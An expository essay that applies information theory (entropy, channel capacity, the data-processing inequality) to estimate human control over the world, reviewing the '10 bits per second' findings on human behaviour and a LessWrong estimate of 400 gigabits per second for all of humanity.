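# Measuring human control over the world, and what it means to lose it

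## Bits, channels, and the difference between influence and control

Measures of human control over the world are meant to quantify how much of what happens is up to us. People decide what to plant, whom to elect and when to turn on the heating. They do not decide when an earthquake comes, and most things depend only partly on human choices. *Biological humans collectively exert at most 400 gigabits/s*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, puts the limit for all living humans together at 400 billion bits per second, though its author later called the opening argument "not quite right". Interest in such measures comes partly from worry about artificial intelligence, since anyone who claims that people are losing control to machines should give some account of how much control people had.

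Nobody disputes that the bit comes from information theory, the mathematics of messages, but using it to measure control raises problems.

### Bits and entropy

A bit is the information someone gains by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. One toss of a fair coin gives one bit. Ten tosses have 1,024 equally likely results and give ten bits, because the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the paper that founded information theory, gave a practical reason for using the logarithm: each added relay doubles the number of states that a bank of relays can take, but an engineer wants a measure that rises by one.

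Most possibilities are not equally likely. Suppose a bent coin lands heads nine times in ten. Heads is barely news, and learning of it gives log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits. Tails is a surprise worth 3.32 bits. Weight each by how often it comes up and the average is 0.47 bits per toss. That average is the entropy of the coin:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is zero when one result is certain, and it is largest when all results are equally likely.

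For people's actions A, the entropy H(A) measures how much an observer who knows their habits still can't predict. Much behaviour is fairly predictable. Shannon estimated that the structure of English, counted over stretches of up to about eight letters, determines roughly half of what a writer puts down, and the writer chooses the other half freely. His extreme case was a machine that computes the digits of π. Its output looks patternless but has zero entropy, because anyone with the same program could produce the same digits without receiving any of them.

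Entropy is not the same as freedom, though. If a careful driver stops at every red light, her actions there have zero entropy, but it would be odd to conclude that she has no control over the car.

### A switch that works nine times in ten

Consider a lamp with a faulty switch. Nine times in ten the lamp does what the person pressed, and one time in ten it does the opposite. The person presses "on" and "off" equally often. An observer who can see only the lamp wants to know which way the person pressed. Before looking, the observer lacks one full bit. After looking, the observer is 90% sure, and the uncertainty that remains is that of the bent coin, 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the mutual information between the press and the lamp:

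I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(X|Y) stands for the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known.

Why 0.53 and not 0.9? Shannon worked through a milder case. A source sends 1,000 binary digits per second and noise flips one in a hundred. The tempting answer is that 990 bits per second get through, but the right answer is 919, because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. He then pushed the noise to the point where the received digits have nothing to do with the sent ones. Half of them are still right by luck, so the tempting method credits the line with 500 bits per second. The recipient could do as well by tossing a coin. (If the lamp glowed blue whenever the switch failed, so that everyone could see the failure, the figure for the switch really would be 0.9 bits.)

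Mutual information depends on how people happen to use the switch. Someone who wants light nine times in ten, and presses accordingly, shares only 0.21 bits per press with the lamp. Channel capacity removes that dependence. It is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the inputs could produce:

C = max I(X;Y), taken over all probability distributions for X

The faulty switch has a capacity of 0.53 bits per press, because choosing each option equally often already maximizes the mutual information. The careful driver always stops at a red light, so the mutual information between her pedals and the car's motion is zero there. The capacity from pedals to car is still close to one bit, because she could have driven on.

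Mutual information alone can't measure control, because it is symmetric and doesn't distinguish causes from signs. Umbrellas on the street carry plenty of information about rain, but opening one doesn't make it rain. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) builds a measure of an agent's control from channel capacity, and therefore requires an intervention, which means setting the action regardless of what would normally prompt it and seeing how the outcome responds. If umbrellas were handed out at random, they would no longer carry information about rain, but a lamp switch set at random would still carry 0.53 bits about the lamp.

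However, channel capacity overstates the control of someone who can act only once. Shannon proved that a sender can use a noisy channel at any rate below its capacity with as few errors as desired, but the proof relies on long messages, with an encoder at one end and a decoder at the other. MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* gives a simple example for a channel that flips 10% of its digits. If the sender repeats every digit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote, the error rate falls to about 3%, at a third of the speed. Reducing it to one in 10¹⁵ this way takes about 60 repetitions. Other codes do much better, but they all need a decoder at the receiving end. A surgeon whose operation succeeds nine times in ten can't reduce her 10% chance of failure this way, because she can't repeat the operation on the same patient and take the majority result.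 Describing her channel only by its capacity of 0.53 bits hides that risk.

### Information cannot grow along the way

Let A stand for human actions and Y for an outcome that they affect. Then

I(A;Y) ≤ H(A) and I(A;Y) ≤ H(Y)

Both limits follow from the definition, because the uncertainty remaining after an observation can't be less than zero. An outcome can't reflect more choice than people put in, or more than the range of possible outcomes allows. The teletype in Shannon's example has 32 symbols, worth up to five bits each, so a petition of a thousand symbols can carry up to 5,000 bits. If the council that receives it can only grant or refuse it, the decision can reflect at most one bit of the petition.

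The data-processing inequality extends the first limit along a chain. If A affects Y only by way of some intermediate M (a machine, an institution, another person), then

I(A;Y) ≤ I(A;M)

Processing at M can easily lose information about A, but it cannot add any. If the output of one of the faulty switches operates another, the lamp matches the press 82% of the time, and the capacity falls from 0.53 bits to 0.32.

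This limit applies only to information. An operator who presses one of two buttons at a dam may release a flood or hold it back, but the choice is only one bit. The intermediate may also draw on other sources. A dam with its own rain gauges can respond to thousands of bits of weather data, so its gates will carry a lot of information about the rain but still no more than one bit about the operator's button. The inequality is useful for setting an upper limit on human control, because a limit on H(A) holds for every outcome that people affect, however long the chain. It does not settle whether the information it limits should be called control.

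### Influence without control

From here on, influence means any causal effect of people's actions, intended or not. Control is the ability to choose an outcome and bring it about reliably. People can have influence without control in more than one way.

A staircase lamp has one switch upstairs and one downstairs. Someone at the bottom can't see the lamp, which is equally likely to be on or off. Pressing her switch always changes the lamp, so her influence on it is complete. But the chance that the lamp ends up on is one half whether she presses or not, so the mutual information between her action and the lamp's final state is zero. If she could see the lamp first, she could press only when it wasn't in the state she wanted, and so remove the full bit of uncertainty about its final state. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) analyses this case as a controller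 that can either leave a binary digit alone or flip it. The controller can remove all the uncertainty about the digit if it knows the initial value, but none if it knows nothing about it. The paper also proves more generally that each bit a controller observes about a system lets it reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit more than it could have without observing the system.

Salge and colleagues find the same thing when measuring the capacity from actions to results, which can be zero when an analyst lumps all the states of the world together even though it is positive in each state separately. So the woman at the staircase has a capacity of one bit if the analyst assumes she knows where she is standing, and zero bits if not.

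A small movement may alter distant weather some weeks later, but nobody can use this to produce a sunny day. Touchette and Lloyd illustrate why with the logistic map, a standard toy model of chaos in which a number x between 0 and 1 turns at each step into rx(1 − x). With r = 4, the gap between two nearby starting points doubles at each step on average, so an error of one part in a billion makes x unpredictable after about thirty steps. A controller can adjust r. If it doesn't know x, its adjustments only disturb the system further, and the best it can do is pick the value of r that spreads the uncertainty most slowly. To hold x in place, it has to measure at least as many bits of information about x at each step as the chaos destroys, which is about one bit when r is near 4. With those measurements, tiny adjustments to r are enough once x is near the target. The atmosphere is much more complicated,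 so this is an analogy and not a proof about weather, but it shows the obstacle well. Small movements can have large effects on the weather, but we lack the measurements and forecasts to know which movement would produce the weather we want.

The climate fails as a case of control for a different reason. Humans have warmed it, and someone who knows how much carbon dioxide they have emitted knows a good deal about the temperature, so there is both a causal link and mutual information between human actions and the outcome. But no one has chosen the temperature. Millions of people chose cars, boilers and steel, and warming was a side effect. Reading I(A;Y) as a measure of control can therefore overstate control, as it does here, or understate it, as on the staircase, where mutual information was zero despite a perfect causal effect.

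A steady outcome is also not enough for control. Touchette and Lloyd treat the ability to limit a system's entropy as necessary for control but not sufficient. A broken heater that holds a bedroom at 40 °C all night removes nearly all uncertainty about the temperature, but it keeps the room at a temperature that benefits nobody.

### Which differences count

Every number so far depends on a decision about which outcomes to count as different. The lamp, for example, counted as either on or off, regardless of its exact brightness. Physicists call this coarse-graining. They divide the detailed states of a system into cells and treat all the states in one cell as the same.

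The number of bits needed to describe a room depends on which variables are used. If the room's thermostat runs from 15 to 30 °C in whole degrees, it has 16 settings, or four bits if all are equally likely. Describing the positions and motions of the room's gas molecules takes far more. Baez (2024) puts the entropy of hydrogen at room temperature and pressure at about 23 bits per molecule. A room of 30 cubic metres holds roughly 7 × 10²⁶ molecules, so if the gas were hydrogen (the figure for air is somewhat different), its exact state would take more than 10²⁸ bits to describe.

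With 16 settings, H(A) is at most four bits, so by the first inequality the molecules can't carry more than four bits about the setting, however finely one describes them. The dial therefore doesn't give anyone 10²⁸ bits of control. The number of bits can become thatlarge only if one also describes the action more finely. No two people turn a dial with exactly the same finger movement, and each movement stirs the air differently. If every such difference counts as a separate action and every arrangement of molecules as a separate outcome, both limits become extremely loose, but the resident is no better able to get the room she wants.

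Salge and colleagues set the level of detail by counting only the results that an agent's own sensors can tell apart. This excludes the molecules, which no resident perceives. But replacing the dial with a digital one that moves in tenths of a degree still raises the capacity by about 3.3 bits, as long as the display shows the extra digit, although hardly anyone would feel the difference between 20.1 and 20.2 °C. A coarser description that counts only "too cold", "comfortable" and "too hot" is closer to what the resident cares about, but it depends on her preferences, which are not part of the definition of a bit. Shannon was explicit that the meaning of a message is irrelevant to the engineering problem he was solving. On his measure, a choice between war and peace has the same value as a choice between tea and coffee, one bit, if the options in each are equally likely.

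A measure of human control thus has to connect several things that information theory treats separately or leaves out. The first is the range of choices people can make, which entropy and capacity can measure once someone has decided which differences in behaviour matter. The second is the effect of those choices, for which mutual information is useful if it is based on interventions and a stated level of detail. The third is how well those effects fit people's goals, which Shannon's theory doesn't cover. The last is the total across people. Shannon showed that the entropy of two events together equals the sum of their separate entropies only if the events are independent, and is otherwise smaller. Two voters who each decide by a private coin toss produce two bits in total, but if the second always copies the first, they produce only one.

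## How many bits per second a person's behaviour carries

Behavioural throughput is the rate, in bits per second, at which a person's actions select among alternatives that count as different for the task. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a review later published in the journal Neuron, concludes that this rate is about 10 bits per second in almost any human activity. Ten bits is a choice among about a thousand alternatives, so the claim is that in any one second a person does one of roughly a thousand things they might have done. The result depends heavily on which alternatives count as different for the task.

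### Signal, noise and the typist

Zheng and Meister explain why the obvious way to measure the variety of someone's behaviour gives no definite answer. An observer would record many one-second snippets of it, with every joint movement and sound, sort them into distinct actions, count how often each occurs, and compute the entropy. The result depends on how finely the observer measures, as it did for the thermostat dial. If the person scratches a toe, an observer measuring in centimetres finds only a few ways of doing it, while one measuring in microns finds enormously many, and the entropy grows with every refinement.

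Their solution is to give the person a task, such as copying a handwritten manuscript on a keyboard. Pressing a different key produces a different text, so it counts as a different action. Holding a key down for 92 milliseconds and not 91 changes nothing in the text, so it is noise. Throughput is then the total entropy of the actions minus the part that is noise:

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

Here A stands for the person's actions in the next second, and C for the context, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far. H(A|C) is the variation that the context doesn't explain, such as typing errors. For a flawless typist it is zero, because anyone holding the manuscript could predict every keystroke. (Read literally, the formula also credits the typist with letters that were predictable anyway, because the text typed so far appears in C but not in the first term. The calculation below avoids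 this by treating the earlier text as known throughout.)

An advanced typist manages 120 words per minute, or two per second. With five characters to a word and about one bit to a character of English, that gives

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Taking the logarithm of the number of keys overstates the typist's information rate, because it treats every letter as equally likely at every moment. Even with only the 26 letters, it gives 4.7 bits per keystroke, or 47 bits per second at ten keystrokes a second. That assumes the typist might produce any of 26¹⁰, or about 140 trillion, ten-letter strings in the next second, and nearly all of those are gibberish. Once someone has typed "the next let", almost anyone can guess the rest of the word, so the keystrokes that complete it carry almost no information. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number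 in brain science’*, an interview with both researchers, Meister puts the number of strings the typist could actually produce in the next second at about 1,000.

Predictable text is also easier to type. Zheng and Meister report that expert typists slow down "precipitously" when typing random characters. If 10 bits per second were a strict limit, they could type only about two random letters a second. The review gives no speed for random text, so it doesn't show how close typists come to that rate.

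The one bit per character is an estimate. In 1948 Shannon estimated that structure determines about half of English, which would leave about 2.3 bits per letter and put the typist at 23 bits per second. Zheng and Meister use his 1951 estimate instead. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* gives a range of 1.0 to 1.5 bits per letter, which would put the typist at 10 to 15 bits per second.

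### Measurements from other activities

Zheng and Meister collect measurements made over most of a century. Their list, sorted here by rate, ranges from about 5 to about 50 bits per second.

| Activity | Bits per second | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits | 4.9 | 1,467 digits recalled after 5 minutes of viewing |
| Choice reactions | about 5 | pressing the right key for one of 2 to 10 lamps |
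| Tetris | about 7 | position and orientation of each piece |
| Typing English | 10 | 10 keystrokes a second, 1 bit each |
| StarCraft (a video game) | 10 | actions per minute, 1 bit each |
| Aimed arm movements | 10–12 | moving rapidly between target areas |
| Blindfold cubing | 11.8 | 65 bits in about 5.5 seconds of inspection |
| Listening to English | about 13 | 160 words a minute, 1 bit a character |
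| Speed cards | 17.7 | order of 52 cards after 12.74 seconds of inspection |
| Reading English | 28–45 | 7 to 9 letters per glance of 200 to 250 milliseconds |
| Speech | 39 | recordings in 17 languages |
| Object recognition | 30–50 | drawings visible for half a second |

The blindfold cubing entry addresses the objection that the typist is slow only because fingers are slow. A competitor looks at a scrambled Rubik's cube, then puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or 2⁶⁵ (the preprint prints 10¹⁶, evidently a slip), so identifying one takes 65 bits. The record holder spent about 5.5 of his 12.78 seconds looking, so he took in 11.8 bits per second. If his hands were the limit, he should have needed far less time to look than to turn the cube. The speed cards entry addresses the further objection that short-term memory limits the cuber.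 Contestants have to retain the order of the deck for five minutes before they recall it, and the record holder still took in 17.7 bits per second.

Zheng and Meister consider many of their figures rough, and the less certain ones accurate to within a factor of two, but some look rougher than that. They list Tetris at 7 bits per second. However, they allow four orientations and nine positions, or 5.2 bits per piece, and the best players place three to four pieces a second, which makes 16 to 21 bits per second. They list StarCraft at 10 but calculate 16.7 in the text, and both figures assume one bit per action, an assumption borrowed from typing. Their reading figure corresponds to 336 to 540 words per minute. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), a review of language in humans and machines, gives 238 words per minute as the normal speed for non-fiction,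 which would be about 20 bits per second.

Other measurements fall at or below the low end of the list. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people pointing with an ordinary mouse reached 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* estimates 3 to 4 bits per second for cognitive control. The rates therefore agree to within about a factor of ten. That is good enough for Zheng and Meister's puzzle, which involves a factor of a hundred million, but anyone who multiplies the rate by the world's population will get a total that is uncertain by about a factor of ten.

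Many of these people were also champions or experts performing at their limit, so 10 bits per second is closer to a peak than to a daily average. Zheng and Meister say that people reach their capacity only in special professional conditions or under competitive pressure, and rarely need 10 bits per second in everyday life.

### Why speech appears as both 13 and 39

The review contains two figures for spoken language, which differ by a factor of three. The lower figure is 13 bits per second. It assumes 160 words per minute, the recommended pace for an English presentation, with five characters per word and one bit per character, as for the typist.

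The higher estimate comes from a 2019 study by Coupé and colleagues, who analysed recordings in 17 languages and multiplied syllables per second by the information in each syllable. Languages that are spoken faster had less information per syllable, and the product was about 39 bits per second in every language. Zheng and Meister point out that this calculation leaves out much of the redundancy of language, and Coupé and colleagues acknowledge in their methods section that the true rate is lower. At 160 words per minute, 39 bits per second would mean nearly three bits per letter.

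The gap comes mostly from how much the listener is assumed to know already. A listener who can use only a little of the preceding speech to guess what comes next learns more from each syllable than one who can use the whole conversation. Both figures are valid, but only the lower one is comparable with the typist's 10 bits per second.

### A half-second glance from 1956

The top of the range, 30 to 50 bits per second for recognizing objects, comes from a 1956 paper by the engineer George Sziklai, *Some studies in the speed of visual perception*. As Zheng and Meister describe it, 50 participants saw a frame of 16 line drawings for half a second. All recognized at least one object, most recognized two, and one recognized three. Sziklai treated each recognition as a choice from about a thousand nouns that are easy to draw.

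A choice among a thousand equally likely nouns carries about 10 bits. Zheng and Meister write that each named item corresponds to 20 bits, and divide by half a second to get 40 bits per second. Twenty bits is about right for two objects, the number most people recognized, but too many for one. At 10 bits per object, a person who recognized one object reached 20 bits per second, and the person who named three reached 60.

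The estimate is generous in other ways. It assumes that a participant was equally likely to see any of the thousand objects. It also divides by only the time the drawings were visible, leaving out the time taken to think of the name and say it. Someone who looks for half a second and then needs two seconds to report what was there has a much lower rate over the whole episode. A burst of 40 bits per second is therefore compatible with a sustained rate nearer 10.

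### Sensory input and the "inner brain"

Far more information enters through the senses than leaves through behaviour. Zheng and Meister estimate the input from a single cone, one of the cells that provide daytime vision. Its voltage varies over about 100 millivolts with about 1 millivolt of noise, and it can change about 20 times a second. They use a standard formula for noisy channels to calculate that the cone carries 270 bits per second. One eye has six million cones, which together carry 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister take a round figure of 10⁹ bits per second for input and divide it by 10 bits per second for output. They call the resulting ratio, 10⁸, the sifting number and describe it as perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science.

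Zheng and Meister divide the brain in two. The "outer brain" exchanges signals with the world through millions of receptors and muscle fibres that work in parallel. The "inner brain" combines the few bits that matter for behaviour at a given moment with goals and memories, and decides what to do. The inner brain seems to do one thing at a time. When two tasks compete, people delay the second, and even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. Zheng and Meister find no convincing explanation for why it works this way when the human prefrontal cortex alone contains enough neurons for 5,000 fruit flies. They speculate that many of these neurons may be needed to switch rapidly between small tasks, such as the 45 involved in making tea.

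The size of the ratio depends on where one measures the input. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, which at a high firing rate carry at most 100 million bits per second. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate of 10 million, scaled up from recordings of guinea pig retinas. With that figure the ratio is still 10⁶, down from 10⁸.

The two figures also differ in what they include. The figure for the eye includes every difference in light that the cones can register, while the figure for behaviour includes only differences that matter to the task. If we applied the task criterion to what reaches the typist's eyes, almost all of it would be noise too, including the grain of the paper and the colour of the ink. The useful part of the manuscript reaches her at 10 bits per second, because that is how fast she types it. If we instead described her movements as finely as the light reaching her eyes,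 her output would be far higher than 10 bits per second.

### Movements nobody decides on

Sauerbrei and Pruszynski make an objection of this kind in a 2025 comment in Nature Neuroscience, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. In Xie and Alanwar's summary, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski accept that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but deny that it holds for movements people control without thinking. By their account, controlling these movements occupies most of the neurons in the brain and spinal cord and makes up most of a person's throughput. Sauerbrei told The New York Times in 2024 that counting the signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", though he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

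It is hard to say how much higher the rate is. Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, offers a rough calculation. If each of 14 major groups of joints can take only 10 positions, and these are recorded 10 times a second, describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second. But this repeats the mistake of counting keys, because it treats each joint as independent of the others and of its own position a tenth of a second earlier. Someone who has seen half a stride can predict most of the rest. The calculation isn't a reliable upper limit either, because 10 positions per joint is very coarse.

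Zheng and Meister do not seem to have published a formal reply. Their review discusses unconscious processing, but mainly on the input side. In the experiments it uses as an example, researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, so the kittens saw a 40-degree range of orientations instead of the usual 180. Even if a kitten's brain adapted perfectly, it would have learned only log₂(180/40), or about two bits, over the whole period. This is a reasonable argument against a large hidden stream of learning from the statistics of what animals see, but it doesn't address how people keep their balance.

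Zheng and Meister's calculation for a fruit fly is a better test. A tethered fly twists when its surroundings rotate, which is much closer to a balance reflex than to a decision. From published data on the twisting force, they obtain 0.62 bits per second, about a hundredth of what a single neuron in a fly's visual system conveys about that kind of motion. So an automatic movement can have a low information rate even when the neurons behind it have a high one. They admit, however, that the measurement covers only one dimension of flight, and that a freely moving insect may have a higher rate. A person who trips has to coordinate many muscles at once. Until someone measures that with the method used for the typist, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's claim is plausible but lacks a good numerical estimate.

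### Which rate matters for control

When a waiter carries a full tray across a crowded restaurant to one of eight tables, picking the table takes three bits, which measure how many outcomes he can select. On the way, his arms and trunk constantly make small corrections to keep the glasses upright. These corrections don't add to the tables he can choose from, but without them he would drop the tray, and control requires bringing about the chosen outcome reliably. By Touchette and Lloyd's limit on feedback, his body has to detect disturbances he can't predict in order to cancel them, and it needs more information the more unpredictable they are. His balance is therefore a measure of how much disturbance he can withstand.

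*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026), a paper on brain–computer interfaces, describes the same division of labour in solving a Rubik's cube. The solver chooses a turn or a practised sequence a few times a second. Trained movements, reflexes, touch and the cube's mechanics do the rest, without adding to the rate of 10 bits per second.

For most outcomes at a distance, I would expect this finer detail to drop out.

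A letter has the same effect whether its writer sat upright or slumped, and a vote counts the same however the voter walked to the polling station. By the data-processing inequality, only differences in behaviour that change the letter or the ballot can affect what follows from it. The slower rate is therefore the relevant one for elections, contracts and instructions. But in surgery or driving on ice, fine movements determine the outcome, so leaving them out understates what the person controls.

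However, even the slower rate doesn't measure how fast people make choices. The copy typist decides nothing about the text, because the manuscript's author already chose the words. In his interview with The Transmitter, Meister describes the human being as "an information-processing link", and the tests with cards, lamps and cubes measure people in that role. Someone or something else selects the information, which people take in through their eyes and pass on through their hands.

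Zheng and Meister's one example of a person really choosing is the game of Twenty Questions. One player thinks of anything, and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. If 20 well-designed questions usually suffice, the first player picked from about a million things, which is 20 bits over a few seconds of thought, or at most 10 bits per second. This suggests that free choice is no faster than copying, but it is a rough estimate, not an experiment.

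Experts differ on how firm the limit is. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that nature seems to have built "a speed limit into our conscious thoughts". Jiang is more cautious, noting that all existing estimates come from people acting through a natural body and on a fixed set of tasks. In Jiang's view, experiments still have to determine whether people form plans faster than their behaviour shows.

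The figure of 10 bits per second depends on which differences in behaviour count, so it is not a physical constant of a person in the way that body temperature is. If the typist plays a piano, the force and timing of each keystroke, which were noise when she typed, become part of the performance. Even if her fingers move just as before, her throughput is different, because a listener cares about differences that a reader of the typescript would never notice. Zheng and Meister give no figure for dancing, since it is hard to say which movements would count as the right ones.

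## The estimate of 400 gigabits per second for all of humanity

LessWrong user benwr published the estimate of 400 billion bits per second on 20 February 2025. The argument starts with an agent making one binary choice per second. However clever the agent is, each choice can at best halve the set of possible worlds, leaving the half the agent prefers. If both options lead to the same result, the choice does not narrow the set at all.

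For the rate at which people choose, benwr takes the highest measured human rate, about 50 bits per second, while noting that most estimates are nearer 10. There are about 8 billion living people. The last step is to suppose that humanity acts as one perfectly rational agent and that everyone's choices are independent of everyone else's. That gives

50 bits/s per person × 8 × 10⁹ people = 4 × 10¹¹ bits/s

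or 400 gigabits per second, a gigabit being a billion bits.

benwr later accepted an objection to the first step from the AI researcher Nate Soares, that pressing one button can start a machine which then goes on choosing on the presser's behalf. The multiplication survives the objection if the total is a limit on how much information people's actions carry, and not on how much those actions can set in motion.

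### Other inputs

The figure of 50 bits per second is the top of Zheng and Meister's range for recognizing drawings at a glance, so it measures how fast people take in information, not how fast they choose. A high figure is acceptable for an upper limit, as long as the true rate isn't higher still. One commenter on the post doubted this, because facial cues and tone of voice may carry information that bypasses deliberate thought. They may, but information that people convey without choosing to, as when they blush, doesn't count toward their control.

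At the more usual 10 bits per second per person, the total is 80 gigabits per second. Both totals assume that nobody sleeps. Allowing for 16 waking hours a day cuts either one by a third. *The global human day* (Fajzel, Galbraith and colleagues, 2023) provides a better figure for waking hours. Using data from more than 140 countries, it estimates that the average person, children included, is asleep or in bed for 9.1 hours a day, which leaves 14.9.

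Fajzel and colleagues also sort waking hours by what people are trying to achieve. People spend the most time, 9.4 hours a day, on human bodies, minds and experiences, from washing and schooling to watching television. They spend another 3.4 hours changing the physical world outside people, by farming, cooking, building and cleaning, for example. The remaining 2.1 hours go to transport and to organizing society through trade, finance, law and government.

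| Hours counted per day | Total at 50 bits/s (gigabits/s) | Total at 10 bits/s (gigabits/s) |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 400 | 80 |
| 16 waking hours | 267 | 53 |
| 14.9 waking hours (Fajzel and colleagues) | 248 | 50 |
| 5.5 hours on the physical world, transport and organization | 92 | 18 |
| 3.4 hours on the physical world only | 57 | 11 |

The last two rows leave out the control that teachers, nurses and parents have over the world, and they overstate the rest because hardly anyone cooks or drives at 10 bits per second for hours. Still, even if the method is right, the choice of inputs changes the estimate by a factor of about 35.

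Lingam, Frank and Balbi (2023), in *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere*, estimate how much information people pass to each other, which is a different quantity from the one benwr estimates. They multiply 8 billion people by 10 listeners each, a tenth of the day spent communicating, and 39 bits per second for speech. The result is about 320 gigabits per second, which is close to benwr's 400 only by coincidence. This method counts a sentence ten times if ten people hear it, but a measure of choice has to count it once, because the speaker chose her words once. Without the copies, about 31 gigabits per second remain, or 10 with the lower estimate of 13 bits per second for speech. The inputs are also hard to reconcile, because if a tenth of humanity is talking at any moment, each to ten people, then on average everyone alive is listening to somebody day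 and night. Lingam and colleagues offer only an order of magnitude, so these problems matter little for their purpose.

### Why adding people up gives only an upper bound

The entropy of two people's joint behaviour is

H(A₁,A₂) = H(A₁) + H(A₂|A₁)

The second term is at most H(A₂), because seeing what the first person did can't, on average, make the second harder to predict. Adding the other people one at a time gives

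H(A₁,…,Aₙ) ≤ H(A₁) + … + H(Aₙ)

The left-hand side is the true figure for humanity, and the right-hand side is benwr's total. They are equal only if everyone's behaviour is independent.

Real choices are far from independent. A commuter does much the same things on Tuesday as on Monday, which lowers her own term in the sum. Millions of people share holidays and mealtimes because of their culture, and people copy each other's slang and investments.

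Lee, Broedersz and Bialek (2013), in *Statistical mechanics of the US Supreme Court*, measured how much this matters in a group of nine. Each justice votes yes or no, so there are 512 possible voting patterns. Lee and colleagues treat yes and no as interchangeable, so each vote is worth one full bit and nine independent justices would produce nine bits. The real justices produced about five, as if the court used only 32 of the 512 patterns. The figure varied little across 18 periods of constant membership. The justices were unanimous in 36% of cases, while nine coin tosses all agree only once in 256. Judges who read the same statute and hear the same arguments will often reach the same answer without copying each other, but the joint entropy falls whether they copy or not.

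Ordinary people's writing provides similar evidence. Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, studied 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts each mentioned most. They estimated how often an ideal algorithm could guess a user's next word, and extrapolated to larger numbers of contacts. The limit was 64% using the past posts of both the user and the contacts, and 61%, or 95% of that, using the contacts' posts alone.

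Much of this predictability is just the structure of English, so it doesn't show that people hardly choose their own words. Posts by unrelated users already gave 51%. The contacts supply about three quarters of the predictability above that baseline, and even an ideal algorithm would miss more than a third of the words. The overlap also doesn't come only from friendship. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, describes a study by Chen and colleagues of people who frequent the same places without having social ties. Three such people together raised the predictability of a person's behaviour to 19.6%, though friends generally did better.

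Nobody seems to have measured the joint entropy of humanity, and we can't estimate it from the court's ratio of five to nine, because people copying one another could reduce the total much further. If people came in groups of a hundred whose members always did the same thing, the total would fall from 400 gigabits per second to 4.

The assumptions of a single rational agent and of independent actions are compatible if the total is a channel capacity, even though a single agent would coordinate its parts. An agent in command of 8 billion bodies could pick any combination of their actions, and the number of combinations sets the limit. Any sensible plan would correlate those actions heavily, for example by having everyone drive on the same side of the road, so low joint entropy doesn't mean that people get less of what they want. A village that agrees at once on where to dig its well produces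 fewer bits than a divided one, but its people are probably happier with the well.

### Eight billion votes and one result

Suppose everyone alive votes yes or no on a single question. If each person is equally likely to vote either way and nobody influences anyone else, the ballots carry 8 billion bits, or one gigabyte, but the yes-or-no result carries at most one bit.

Most of the information is lost when the votes are counted. The count discards who voted which way and leaves a number between zero and 8 billion, which can hold at most 33 bits. (If voters toss coins, it holds about 17.5 bits, because totals near 4 billion are much more likely than others.) Checking whether the number exceeds 4 billion then leaves a single bit. By the data-processing inequality, anything that depends on the ballots only through the result, such as a law that takes effect if "yes" wins, can carry at most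 one bit about them.

benwr's estimate of 400 gigabits per second is a limit on the bits that people emit. It also limits the bits that reach a given outcome, but for elections, treaties and most other things that people argue about, the number of possible results is a far tighter limit.

The obvious ways to divide the one bit among voters give shares that don't add up to one. *Voting power* (2010) uses information theory to define two measures for a single voter. "Informativeness" is the average uncertainty about the result that disappears when only that voter has voted. "Control", which has a narrower sense here than elsewhere in this report, is the average uncertainty that remains when everyone else has voted.

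If 8 billion and one people vote by tossing coins, with the extra voter ruling out a tie, each voter's informativeness is about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ bits, and these sum to 0.46 bits. The article's "control" is larger. A voter decides the outcome when the others split evenly, which happens in about one in 112,000 such votes, so each person has about 9 × 10⁻⁶ bits of control. Summed over everyone, that is 71,000 bits of control over a one-bit decision.

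Correlation between votes also changes the total. Lee and colleagues found that on the Supreme Court of 1994 to 2005, a single justice's vote gave between 0.14 and 0.55 bits of information about the court's decision. The nine figures add up to 3.1 bits, although a decision between two outcomes contains at most one bit, because the votes of justices who tend to agree give largely the same information.

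Real elections use very little of what people could express. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, analyses democracy as a communication technology with bandwidth and latency. Tang counts a vote among eight candidates every four years as three bits. A person acting at 10 bits per second produces that much in 0.3 seconds, but nearly everything else people do in those four years affects smaller things. If everyone alive chose between tea and coffee tomorrow morning, with even odds, their choices would carry 8 billion bits, as many as the world referendum, and each bit would determine what one person drank.

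### Whether the number is large or small

Another commenter asked benwr whether 400 gigabits per second was supposed to be a small number. That rate allows a choice, every second, among 2 to the power of 400 billion possibilities, a number with about 120 billion digits. The commenter gave up computing it when the program used too much memory. The commenter also asked which important task would need more control than this.

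The first question has no answer until someone names such a task. Choosing a setting for a 16-step thermostat in each of 8 billion rooms takes 32 billion bits, which humanity could supply in less than a tenth of a second at benwr's rate. Specifying the exact state of the gas in one of those rooms takes more than 10²⁸ bits, which would take all of humanity about 800 million years. Some tasks need a steady rate of bits rather than a fixed total. Holding the chaotic logistic map in place takes about one bit per step, so at one step per second, 400 gigabits per second would be enough for at most 400 billion such systems.

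How much control is enough against an opponent depends on the opponent's options. A goalkeeper who can only dive left or right has one bit of control. That is enough against a striker who always shoots low into one corner or the other, if the keeper can see which in time, but not against one who also varies the height. A comparison with a rival firm, an invading army or an AI system must likewise include its options.

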